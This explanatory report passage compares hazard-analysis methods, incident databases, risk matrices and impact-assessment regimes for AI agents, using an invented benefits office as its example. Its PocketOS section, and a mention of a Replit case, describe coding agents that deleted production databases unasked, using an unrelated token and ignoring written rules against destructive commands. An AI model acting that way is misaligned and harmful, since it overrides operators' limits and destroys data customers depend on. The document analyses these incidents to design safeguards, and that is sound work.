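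### What each method misses

FMEA can reveal the outdated rule if someone thinks to list the rulebook as a part. But analysts usually ask how a part fails, so they can miss an old rulebook that still loads and returns an answer. Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside for this reason, judging it less suited to risks that arise from how components interact.

STPA has a different weakness, which is the amount of work it can require. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that the number of items can grow exponentially. Suppose the agent has five control actions and the analyst asks four questions about each, counting "too soon" and "too long" as one, for a total of 20 questions. If the answers depend on three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the household has children, there are eight combinations of conditions and 160 questions. Each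 further condition doubles the total.

STPA also doesn't show which scenarios matter most. Carlucci and colleagues left theirs unranked because the public record has no data on how often they happen. They add that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same sources and find different hazards.

Their study is the most direct recent comparison of hazard-analysis methods on an AI system, though it does not test FMEA. They reconstructed a typical AI company from public documents, assumed it already had safeguards such as human review and automated monitoring, and applied three methods to its coding agent.

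One analysis used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that looks for gaps in a written plan. It produced about 50 items across a control structure of 21 rows. The plan named no person or team responsible for four control actions, including pausing the system. It also gave someone authority to expand the agent's use but gave nobody authority to reduce it.

The STPA analysis covered six losses, eight hazards and three controllers. The scenarios the researchers highlight involve delay. The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variation in daily work can add up to an accident. Using this method, the researchers modeled six functions and found four patterns. In one, staff gradually relax several safeguards for the same reasons, such as too many false alarms, until all of them let the same problem through. In another,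 the company upgrades its model overnight, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

The comparison supports the claim that people using different methods notice different problems, but it doesn't show which method is best. The three methods count different things, the researchers had no list of real failures to check against, and they used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios.

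Evidence from other fields supports this. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focus on different aspects of risk and can lead to different remedies. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two comparisons on autonomous ships that favoured STPA, and one on automatic car brakes in which all four methods had advantages and disadvantages.

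The analysis need not take a prohibitive amount of work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google judged that if the analysis had come first, the defects they found would probably have led it to prevent at least four major incidents. That is the company's own estimate in hindsight, but the effort is modest compared with the possible losses. A city office could reasonably start by applying STPA to the few actions that can cut off a household's money, and then apply FMEA to the parts those actions depend on.

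### When nobody can list what the agent will do

Both methods require a list of either parts or control actions. Engineers can write that list for a narrow system. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robot safety, argues that this approach fails once people can give a robot open-ended instructions. Engineers used to list functions such as "navigate" and "lift" and look up the dangers of each. Now the robot's behaviour, and therefore its danger, is determined only when the user makes a request.

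Regulators have the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems partly by intended use, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the use of a general-purpose agent is hard to determine in advance. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and rules out high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms of service.

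The severity of the problem depends on the task and the tools. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a range of tasks, from those where the request specifies all the relevant objects, rules and people to those where the agent discovers them as it works. A benefits agent given one form and one rulebook is near the first end. It moves towards the other if the office tells it to "resolve the case" and lets it search every shared folder.

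*How are AI agents used?* (2026) similarly distinguishes narrow tools, which might only send a payment, from general-purpose ones, which let the agent operate a whole computer by mouse clicks. An analyst can work through "send payment" as in the table above, but the single entry "use the computer" covers more actions than anyone could write down.

It helps to start from possible losses, because there are few of them even when an agent can do many things. The office can't predict everything a general-purpose agent might try, but it can trace every route by which anything could reach the payment system. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work. The office might specify scanned payslips in two languages and exclude households with income from abroad. That makes the analysis manageable,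 but keeping the agent within those conditions also requires limits on its permissions.

Another approach is to generate many scenarios with a language model, as La Malfa and colleagues did. They then added 222 recorded workplace incidents and 11 failures from a live exercise in which people tried to make agents misbehave. Their 15 categories cover all of these cases, so they are a useful starting point for a planning meeting. But a set of plausible scenarios generated by a model may still leave out strange ones.

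An office also cannot take a complete list of unintended actions from science. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that there is often no consensus on how to characterise even a single agent's failures or gauge their frequency. Any list should therefore leave room for actions that nobody foresaw.

### The PocketOS deletion

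One such action affected PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicle tracking, on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

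Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token to delete the volume. A token is a string of characters that proves to a service that a request has permission. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know that it also allowed deleting data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's programming interface deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers depended on.

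On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes Railway's chief executive confirming that the company restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Accounts that describe the data as permanently lost therefore rely on his first statement, written before the recovery.

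The two companies also differ about the backups and the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane complained that every token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but Railway's design didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Both agree that the token could do far more than its job required.

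When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The model generated this text after the event in answer to a question, so it might not describe what led to the deletion, although Crane calls it a confession. The token and the command are firmer evidence, as are the written instructions against destructive commands, which did not stop the agent.

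FMEA might have produced a row for "agent runs a destructive command". The team would then have looked for a control, and could easily have written down the instruction that PocketOS already had. There was little to find in the other parts, because the token worked and Railway's interface carried out a valid request.

The second step of STPA, drawing who controls what, had the best chance of exposing the danger. A correct drawing would have had an arrow from the coding agent to the live database, and the question about wrong actions would then have led to "the agent deletes a volume that holds live data". But PocketOS would have had to draw the arrows from what each token could actually do, because a drawing based on what Crane believed would have left out the arrow to the live database. Carlucci and colleagues note a related limitation of their own study, which had to rely on documents about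 how people are supposed to work instead of observing how they do.

Railway could have found its part of the problem by comparing two ways to delete a volume. Customers who deleted one from its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but there was no such delay when a program sent the same request. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that the 48-hour delay now applied to both.

All this is easier to see afterwards, but the benefits office could apply the lesson in advance by looking for stored credentials on every machine its agent can use and checking what each credential permits. A token for printing letters might also let its holder change bank details.

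The office should also check where it keeps its backups. Crane believed that his backups had disappeared with the data because Railway stored both in the same volume. If the office keeps its only backup of the payment records in the same place as the originals, one command could delete both.

### Incident databases as a checklist

Before PocketOS lost its live database, a similar case was reported in July 2025, when a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted one during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes that case among 487 records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents, each with a public source and a supporting quotation.

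A deployer can use such records as a checklist. For each one, it notes the kind of system, the trigger, the action and the consequence, and asks what the equivalent would be in its own work. For the benefits office, the Replit case becomes "the agent changes payment records while the supervisor has frozen them to load new rules". If that scenario is missing from its analysis, the office adds it.

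The same exercise can reveal gaps in a ready-made test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case is a prompt injection attack, and the cases cover only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system. But 92 of the registry's records involve no attacker, and 87 of those had real consequences for somebody, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still do what the one at PocketOS did.

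General databases of AI incidents are larger. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on contributors' submissions and human editors. They counted 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, plus 5,312 hazards that had not yet caused harm. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories in four-day windows, so it may count an article about the same event a week later as a second incident.

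None of these totals shows how often AI fails. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if half of all cases passed each filter (an invented figure), only one in 64 would enter the database.

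The incidents that get reported are not typical. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking customer is more likely to be reported than slow harm spread across poor households. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that relying on the media overrepresents large English-speaking companies. Trends over time are no more reliable, because public attention brings in more reports while routine use makes each failure less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes both effects and suggests that underreporting is probably much larger.

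In Kumar and colleagues' registry, among records of generative AI agents that took an action, 8% of those about assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This difference is not strong evidence against autonomy, because most of the records about assistants come from researchers who demonstrated or reported a weakness before anyone got hurt. One security website also supplied 75 of the 336 records in the comparison. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate any failure rate. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and this interest is another reason to use the registry for ideas rather than rates.

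The registry also leaves out older, non-generative systems that decide eligibility, although their past mistakes may be the closest precedents for the benefits office wrongly stopping someone's housing support. The office is more likely to find those mistakes in court judgments, ombudsman reports and its own appeal files.

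## Estimating harm to people outside the organisation

Once the benefits office has a list of unintended actions, it needs to estimate how much harm each could do. Organisations tend to start with their own losses, such as staff time, compensation and bad press. When the agent wrongly stops a payment, those losses are small. The city saves money at first, because it keeps the payment until somebody notices the mistake. The late rent, the bank charge and the landlord's warning letter harm other people, but they don't appear in the city's accounts.

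The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* tells organisations to estimate the severity and likelihood of harm to the people a system affects, and to list legal, commercial and reputational risks separately. It also tells them to consider the consequence of not deploying the system, which for the office means the 50 payments that staff wrongly stop each month.

### What the deployer's accounts leave out

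A household on housing support can't take its claim to another city, didn't choose the agent, and may not know that one decided its case. To get its money back, it has to realise that the letter is wrong, find the right documents and wait for an answer. If only one in four of these households appealed (an invented figure), the office would receive five appeals a month and might conclude that the agent makes five mistakes instead of 20. The households that don't appeal may also be the ones with the least time, health or command of the language, so appeals are also a poor guide to how severe the harm is.

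*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (UK Government Communications, 2025) warns that without structured criteria, organisational politics, media attention and personal preferences influence risk assessment more than potential impact does. Scoring every hazard on the same dimensions makes it harder for these influences to distort the estimate. The table compares ordinary errors with the fault from the hazard analysis in which the council raises the income limit and the agent keeps applying the old one. All the entries are invented.

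| Dimension | Ordinary errors | Old-rule fault |
|---|---|---|
| Number affected | 20 households a month | 800 households at once |
| Severity | Usually one late payment | One late payment at first, several if appeals pile up |
| Vulnerability | A mixture of households | Incomes just above the old limit, so slightly better off than most |
| Reversibility | Back pay within a week | Back pay after months for some, and an eviction may be permanent |
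| Time to discovery | Days, if the household phones | Longer, because the agent is following its instructions |
| Spread through other institutions | A landlord or a bank | Landlords, the arrears system, courts and advice centres together |

The old-rule fault scores lower than ordinary errors on vulnerability and the same or higher on everything else. A single total would hide that difference, so the office should record the separate scores before combining them.

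### Twenty households a month or 800 at once

If the agent's ordinary errors are independent of one another, their number will vary little, staying between 11 and 29 in more than 19 months out of 20. The old-rule fault is a correlated failure, and chance alone would never produce a month with 800 extra errors. The Australian Government gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a biased shortlisting tool could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices.

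A monthly average hides such a fault. Let p be the chance that the agent misses a rule change in this way. The city's rules change every two months, so the long-run average number of wrongly stopped households a month is

20 + 800 × p/2 = 20 + 400p.

If the agent misses one rule change in 30, or one every five years, it wrongly stops an average of about 33 households a month, well below the 50 that staff wrongly stop. No single month is close to that average, because nearly every month has about 20 errors and one month in 60 has about 820.

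Early experience can be just as misleading. With the same p, the agent has a (29/30)⁶ chance, or about 82%, of getting through its first six rule changes without the fault. So the office's first annual report would probably show only the 20 errors a month. The agent would pass if the acceptance threshold applied only to the average.

The harm can also grow faster than the number of households affected. Suppose the appeals team can restore 40 payments a week, another invented figure. The team clears an ordinary month's 20 errors within a week, so over a year 240 households wait a week each. After the old-rule fault, the first 40 households wait one week, the next 40 wait two, and so on until the last 40, who wait 20, for a total of 8,400 weeks. The fault affects about three times as many households as a year of ordinary errors but causes 35 times as much waiting.

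Correlated errors may be easier to correct because they share a cause. If the office logged which income limit the agent applied to each case, it could find all 800 households and restart their payments together. Without that log, each household would have to notice the error in its own case and appeal.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Welfare agencies have already produced correlated failures on a far larger scale without modern AI. In 2015 the Australian government started an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the income people reported each fortnight with the tax office's annual figure. If the two differed and the person didn't adequately explain why, the scheme could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

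Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim benefits while out of work for the other half. Averaging assigned them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, so it could show a debt that didn't exist. The fault was in the method, so it could recur for anyone with uneven earnings. People then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

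Lawyers in the social services department had advised in December 2014 that such averaging did not appear consistent with the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, began ruling against debts based on it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The royal commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

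In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters. It often demanded that they repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Officials and a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm, but a risk-scoring model also helped select applications for checks. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the administration's use of nationality in that model was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

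Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman called for compensation that August. The government did not start paying it until the end of 2019, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

In both countries, somebody inside the government had identified the problem years before it acted. The benefits office should therefore measure time to discovery up to the moment someone with enough authority stops the agent. If it counts only the time until the first complaint or memo, it could leave out years of harm. It should also watch especially closely for errors that save it money, because they will not show up in its budget reports.

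### Risk matrices and how they mislead

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination a rating such as "low" or "high". Khlaaf adapts one from the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and together they form a hazard risk index, such as 2C. Starting with the worst hazards, the team adds safeguards and rates each hazard again until no unacceptable risk remains.

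Khlaaf's version puts a serious error in severity category 2 if it affects many people and in category 3 if it affects a few. The office might therefore rate its ordinary errors 3A and the old-rule fault 2C. The military standard classes both ratings as "serious", so the matrix gives the office no reason to treat the two hazards differently.

Each cell also covers a very wide range of probabilities. Khlaaf's example of an "occasional" hazard has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If the office uses that range for the chance of the old-rule fault in a given month, the fault adds an average of 0.8 to 80 wrongly stopped households a month. Adding the 20 ordinary errors gives a total of about 21 to 100, from less than half the staff's 50 to twice as many, and the index is 2C across that whole range.

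Worse, a matrix can put risks in the wrong order, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides both scales at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both values are below 0.5, medium if one is above, and high if both are. The following hazards fit a pattern Cox used, in which probability equals 0.75 minus severity.

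| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |

The hazard with the lowest rating has the highest risk. Every hazard on the line that the matrix rates low has a risk of at least 0.125, and every one that it rates medium has less. An organisation with such hazards would do better to choose its priorities at random than to follow the matrix. This pattern matters in practice because common failures are often mild and severe ones are often rare, as in the benefits office.

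Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. A team can still use a matrix to sort a long list of hazards in an afternoon, but should not use it to settle whether the office releases the agent.

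### Ranges, scenarios and expert judgement

The simplest alternative is to keep the numbers and state how uncertain they are. Suppose the office believes the chance of missing a rule change is between 1 in 60 and 1 in 6. By the formula above, the agent would wrongly stop an average of 27 to 87 households a month, and the chance of at least one 800-household failure in a year would be between about 10% and 67%.

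The range includes the staff's 50, so the office cannot yet claim that the agent would be an improvement. The two averages are equal when 20 + 400p = 50, which gives a p of 0.075, or about 1 in 13. If the office can show that the agent will miss fewer than 1 in 13 rule changes, it can claim that the agent would do better than the staff on average. The office would still have to decide whether a 10% chance of an 800-household failure is acceptable, because comparing averages doesn't settle that.

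A scenario estimate follows one failure from start to finish, with a number at each step. For example, the agent misses a rule change on the 1st of the month and stops 800 payments. The first household phones on the 4th, the supervisor suspends the agent on the 9th, and rent is due on the 12th. The office then changes one assumption at a time. If it can restart all the payments by the 11th, most households will pay their rent on time, although the number of errors is the same. If the supervisor is on holiday, most households will miss the due date. The scenario shows the effect of the rent deadline, which the error rate and the matrix both leave out.

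Some of these figures will have to come from people's judgement. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior or most confident person may set the number for everyone. Structured methods such as the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) try to prevent that. Experts first estimate privately, usually giving a range and a best guess. They then compare and discuss the anonymous answers and revise their own in private, and an organiser combines the results.

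In the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model", the experts also answer questions to which the organiser already knows the answers, and those whose ranges are both accurate and narrow get more weight. The benefits office could ask a policy officer, a payments engineer and a tenants' adviser how many of the city's last 12 rule changes reached every caseworker on time, and compare their answers with the records. Accurate, narrow ranges would be some reason to trust their estimates for the agent. They would be less reason to trust estimates about failures unlike any the city has had, and all of the experts might overlook the same failure.

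### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires departments to assess harm to the public with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored online questionnaire. A city office could also use the questionnaire, which has an open licence.

A team with expertise in law, data, technology and the service itself first completes the form at the start of the design phase. The team answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of those points, questions about impact for 52, and questions about the type of decision for only 8. The impact questions cover rights, health and economic interests, as well as how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed.

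The team then answers 41 questions about safeguards, including whom it consulted and how people can challenge a decision. The answers are worth up to 77 points. If they earn at least 80% of those points, the form deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The final percentage determines the level.

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
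| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

Suppose the benefits office scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of 169 and puts the agent at level III. If its safeguards score 61 points, or 79% of the maximum, the agent stays at level III. With 62 points, the office passes the 80% mark, so its risk score falls to 76.5 and the agent drops to level II. One more safeguard, even a minor one, can therefore change the office's duties, but raising the safeguard score from 20 points to 60 would not change them.

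A more serious weakness is that the Secretariat tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it means that an office that has never investigated how long a wrongful stop lasts could get a lower risk score than one that has found it lasts for months. An office that puts safety first should give an unknown risk the highest score until it has evidence.

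The level determines how much human involvement and what kind of outside review the directive requires. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to peer review (2025) lists government experts, academics, civil society researchers and outside vendors as possible reviewers. For levels II to IV, it recommends consulting affected groups on the review where possible. Some duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice, monitoring outcomes and providing a way to challenge decisions.

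Other duties do not apply at lower impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in Employment Insurance list "None" under training, business continuity and approval to operate, but they require the department to explain the principal factors behind a decision and tell people how to challenge it.

Before the system goes into use, the department completes the form again to check that the answers match what it built, and publishes the result. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and update it whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews where a system handles many cases or its surroundings change quickly. Both conditions apply to an office with 10,000 cases a month and new rules every two months.

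### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out an unscored fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, with an exception for critical infrastructure. It also applies to deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recital 96 of the Act names housing and social services among the public services that private organisations may provide, so a city could not avoid the assessment by hiring a contractor to run its benefits office.

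If the invented city were in the EU, its agent would almost certainly count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that decide who gets essential public benefits. The office would have to describe six things.

| What Article 27 requires | What the office might write |
|---|---|
| The process that will use the system | Deciding reported changes in income, rent and household members |
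| The period and frequency of use | Every working day, for 10,000 cases a month |
| The groups it is likely to affect | Households on housing support, especially those with irregular wages |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongly stopped payments, both 20 a month and 800 at once |
| Human oversight | Who approves which decisions and who can suspend the agent |
| Measures if the harm occurs | Emergency payments, a complaints line and a named person in charge |

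The office would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems, using an official template. It could reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or rely on one from the provider, but it would have to update any information that went out of date. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public authorities, divides the work into five phases.

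Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the office must abandon its plan. The office could describe the 800-household fault accurately, notify the regulator, and meet the article's requirements without reducing the risk, although other parts of the Act might prevent it from going ahead. The assessment therefore cannot replace the office's own threshold for acceptable risk.

The duty was meant to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it shortly before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and missing guidance. Under the amending law that the Council of the EU (2026) adopted in June, the rules for systems such as the benefits agent apply from December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities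 must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A city that introduces its agent in 2027 might therefore have almost three more years before the law requires an assessment.

The amendments also make the assessment easier to complete. Deployers can now cite or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire that may include an automated tool. Deployers would still have to add harms that have little to do with personal data, because an agent can handle a payslip lawfully but apply the wrong income limit.

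### Whether assessments change decisions

Most of the evidence concerns whether organisations complete and publish assessments. Canadian departments were slow to start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that they had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The World Privacy Forum (2024) later named several agencies that had used the process, including the federal police and the departments for employment and transport.

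Publishing the assessments can help outsiders. In the same research, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute republished, an immigration lawyer describes using the assessments to understand systems that influence clients' cases. This helps people who challenge decisions, but it comes after the government has chosen to use the system.

The American record suggests that the way agencies classify AI uses can weaken oversight of their harms. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared the government's lists of its AI systems from year to year. Of the 272 uses they found that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Most of the entries gave no reason or only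 a template sentence. Some of the 44 may have deserved the lower classification, but the public cannot tell which.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined Canada's register of 409 federal AI systems. Drawing on earlier research, they note that the effect of an impact assessment depends on the institution's incentives and on how it carries out the assessment. Neither study compares assessed projects with similar unassessed ones, so neither can measure how often an assessment stops or alters a system.

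A written warning may not be enough, since the government started Robodebt despite legal advice against income averaging. The benefits office can at least check whether its assessment affects its plan for the agent. It can write the plan down beforehand, including which decisions the agent will make alone, and list afterwards what the assessment changed. If the 800-household fault appears in the assessment and the plan stays the same, the office should have to explain why.

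## Limiting what the system may do

The most direct way to put safety ahead of capability is to let the agent do less. If the benefits office's assessment finds a fault that could affect 800 households, the office can try to make the agent more accurate, but it can also take away the agent's power to stop payments. The office would then save less than it hoped, but the households' safety would depend less on an error rate that nobody has measured.

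### Seven limits, from strongest to weakest

The strongest limit is to use no AI at all. This prevents every failure of the agent, including those that no hazard analysis listed, but the office loses whatever the agent would have done better than its staff. On the expected figures, that means 30 more wrongly stopped payments a month. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers who help people claim food assistance answered 49% of a set of difficult questions correctly on their own, and 70% when they saw a chatbot's suggestions. Banning the chatbot would have prevented the errors its suggestions caused, but the caseworkers would have made more errors overall.

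The next option is simpler software. An ordinary program that compares a household's income with the limit gives the same answer every time, and nobody can redirect it by hiding a command in a tenancy agreement. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum guide produced with the consultancy Capgemini, suggests using an agent where people can describe the goal and the constraints but not every step. By that test, the office might need AI to read a letter about a new lodger, but not to do the arithmetic afterwards. Staff would have to handle every case the program's rules don't cover. Simpler software can also be wrong, as Robodebt's income averaging was, and it wouldn't prevent the old-rule fault, since a program with an outdated income limit would wrongly stop the same payments.

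An agent with read-only access can gather documents and draft a decision, but it can't change a record. IMDA describes agents at Bank of Singapore that read tax submissions and company reports and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. Staff then check and approve the memo. With this limit, people still have to make and enter every decision. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, also limits what its payroll agent can read. It keeps salaries and bank details in protected hardware and gives the agent only reference codes. This prevents the agent from leaking the figures, but also from flagging any that look wrong.

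Caps limit how much an agent can do at once. Before each of Terminal 3's monthly payroll runs, the human resources director sets a maximum for the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything above it. The benefits office could cap the number of payments the agent stops in a day. Suppose the agent normally stops 30 payments each working day, or 600 a month, of which 20 are wrong (all figures for the office are invented). A cap of 50 a day would rarely interfere with normal work, but it would cut the old-rule fault from 800 households in one night to 50 at most, and hitting the cap would alert the supervisor. The cap would not prevent the 20 ordinary errors. Nor would it stop a fault that added 15 wrong stops a day, which would stay under the cap and reach 300 households in 20 working days.

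A delay gives people time to cancel an action that is hard to undo, as Railway's 48-hour wait now does for deleted databases. The office could give each household ten days' notice before a payment stops. If one in four households facing a wrong stop objected, the notice would prevent five of the 20 errors a month. But the city would also pay ten more days of support in each of the 580 correct cases, which comes to about 190 monthly payments.

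Requiring approval means a person has to agree before the agent acts. This can catch a single wrong decision that a daily cap would let through, but only if the person notices the mistake. The main drawback is the staff time it takes. Approving all 10,000 cases would use up much of the saving, whereas approving only the 600 stops, at ten minutes each, would take 100 hours a month.

Reviewing decisions afterwards is the weakest limit, because the household has already lost its money by the time the reviewer finds the error. A random sample of 60 of the month's 600 stops would contain, on average, two of the 20 wrong ones. Such reviews are cheap and can reveal a pattern that nobody would see in a single case. They suit actions that staff can quickly undo.

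### Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. The framework treats an agent's action-space and autonomy as separate things to limit. The action-space depends on which systems the agent's tools can reach, from an isolated test environment to outside services, and on whether the agent can change anything there. Autonomy depends partly on the instructions, because an agent that has to follow a detailed procedure makes fewer decisions than one told to use its own judgement. Autonomy also depends on how closely people are involved, for which IMDA gives four levels.

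| Level of human involvement | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes and a person operates | A caseworker approves every action, even opening a file |
| The agent and a person collaborate | A caseworker approves significant steps, such as any change to a record, and can take over at any time |
| The agent operates and a person approves | A caseworker approves only critical steps, such as stopping a payment |
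| The agent operates and a person observes | Staff at most audit the log afterwards |

IMDA also lists factors that make some uses of agents riskier. Harm tends to be more severe where the field tolerates few errors, or where the agent can see sensitive data, change records or take actions that are hard to reverse. Errors are more likely where the agent has more autonomy, a more complex task or a more complex design, or where an outside company runs it. IMDA counts access to external systems as a factor in both severity and likelihood, because the agent can leak data to those systems and attackers can reach the agent through them.

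The benefits agent does badly on most of these factors. The office should put most of its effort into what the agent may write to, how reversible its actions are and how much it decides alone, since it can't change how little room for error rent money leaves or the fact that payslips are private. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggest asking first whether the agent needs a given tool for its task, and then considering every action the tool would make possible.

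IMDA advises enforcing limits through access controls instead of written instructions wherever possible. If the agent must not edit bank details, the office should withhold any credential that would let it, because an instruction is less dependable. PocketOS had written instructions against destructive commands, and its agent deleted the database anyway. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, which another AI model may filter better.

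One of IMDA's company cases shows how an organisation can set different limits for different tasks. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Beforehand, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

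| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the person who made it, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

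A reviewer audits a sample of the tier 1 decisions every two weeks. The change took 45 days and saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos automated most of the work, but not the tenth of requests where a mistake could do the most damage.

However, the tiers are only as good as the scores. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but after an engineer withdraws access, the person still knows what they read. The person who confirms a password reset also requested it, so the confirmation is little protection against an impostor. IMDA's account gives the savings but no error rates, so it illustrates a method but doesn't show how well it worked.

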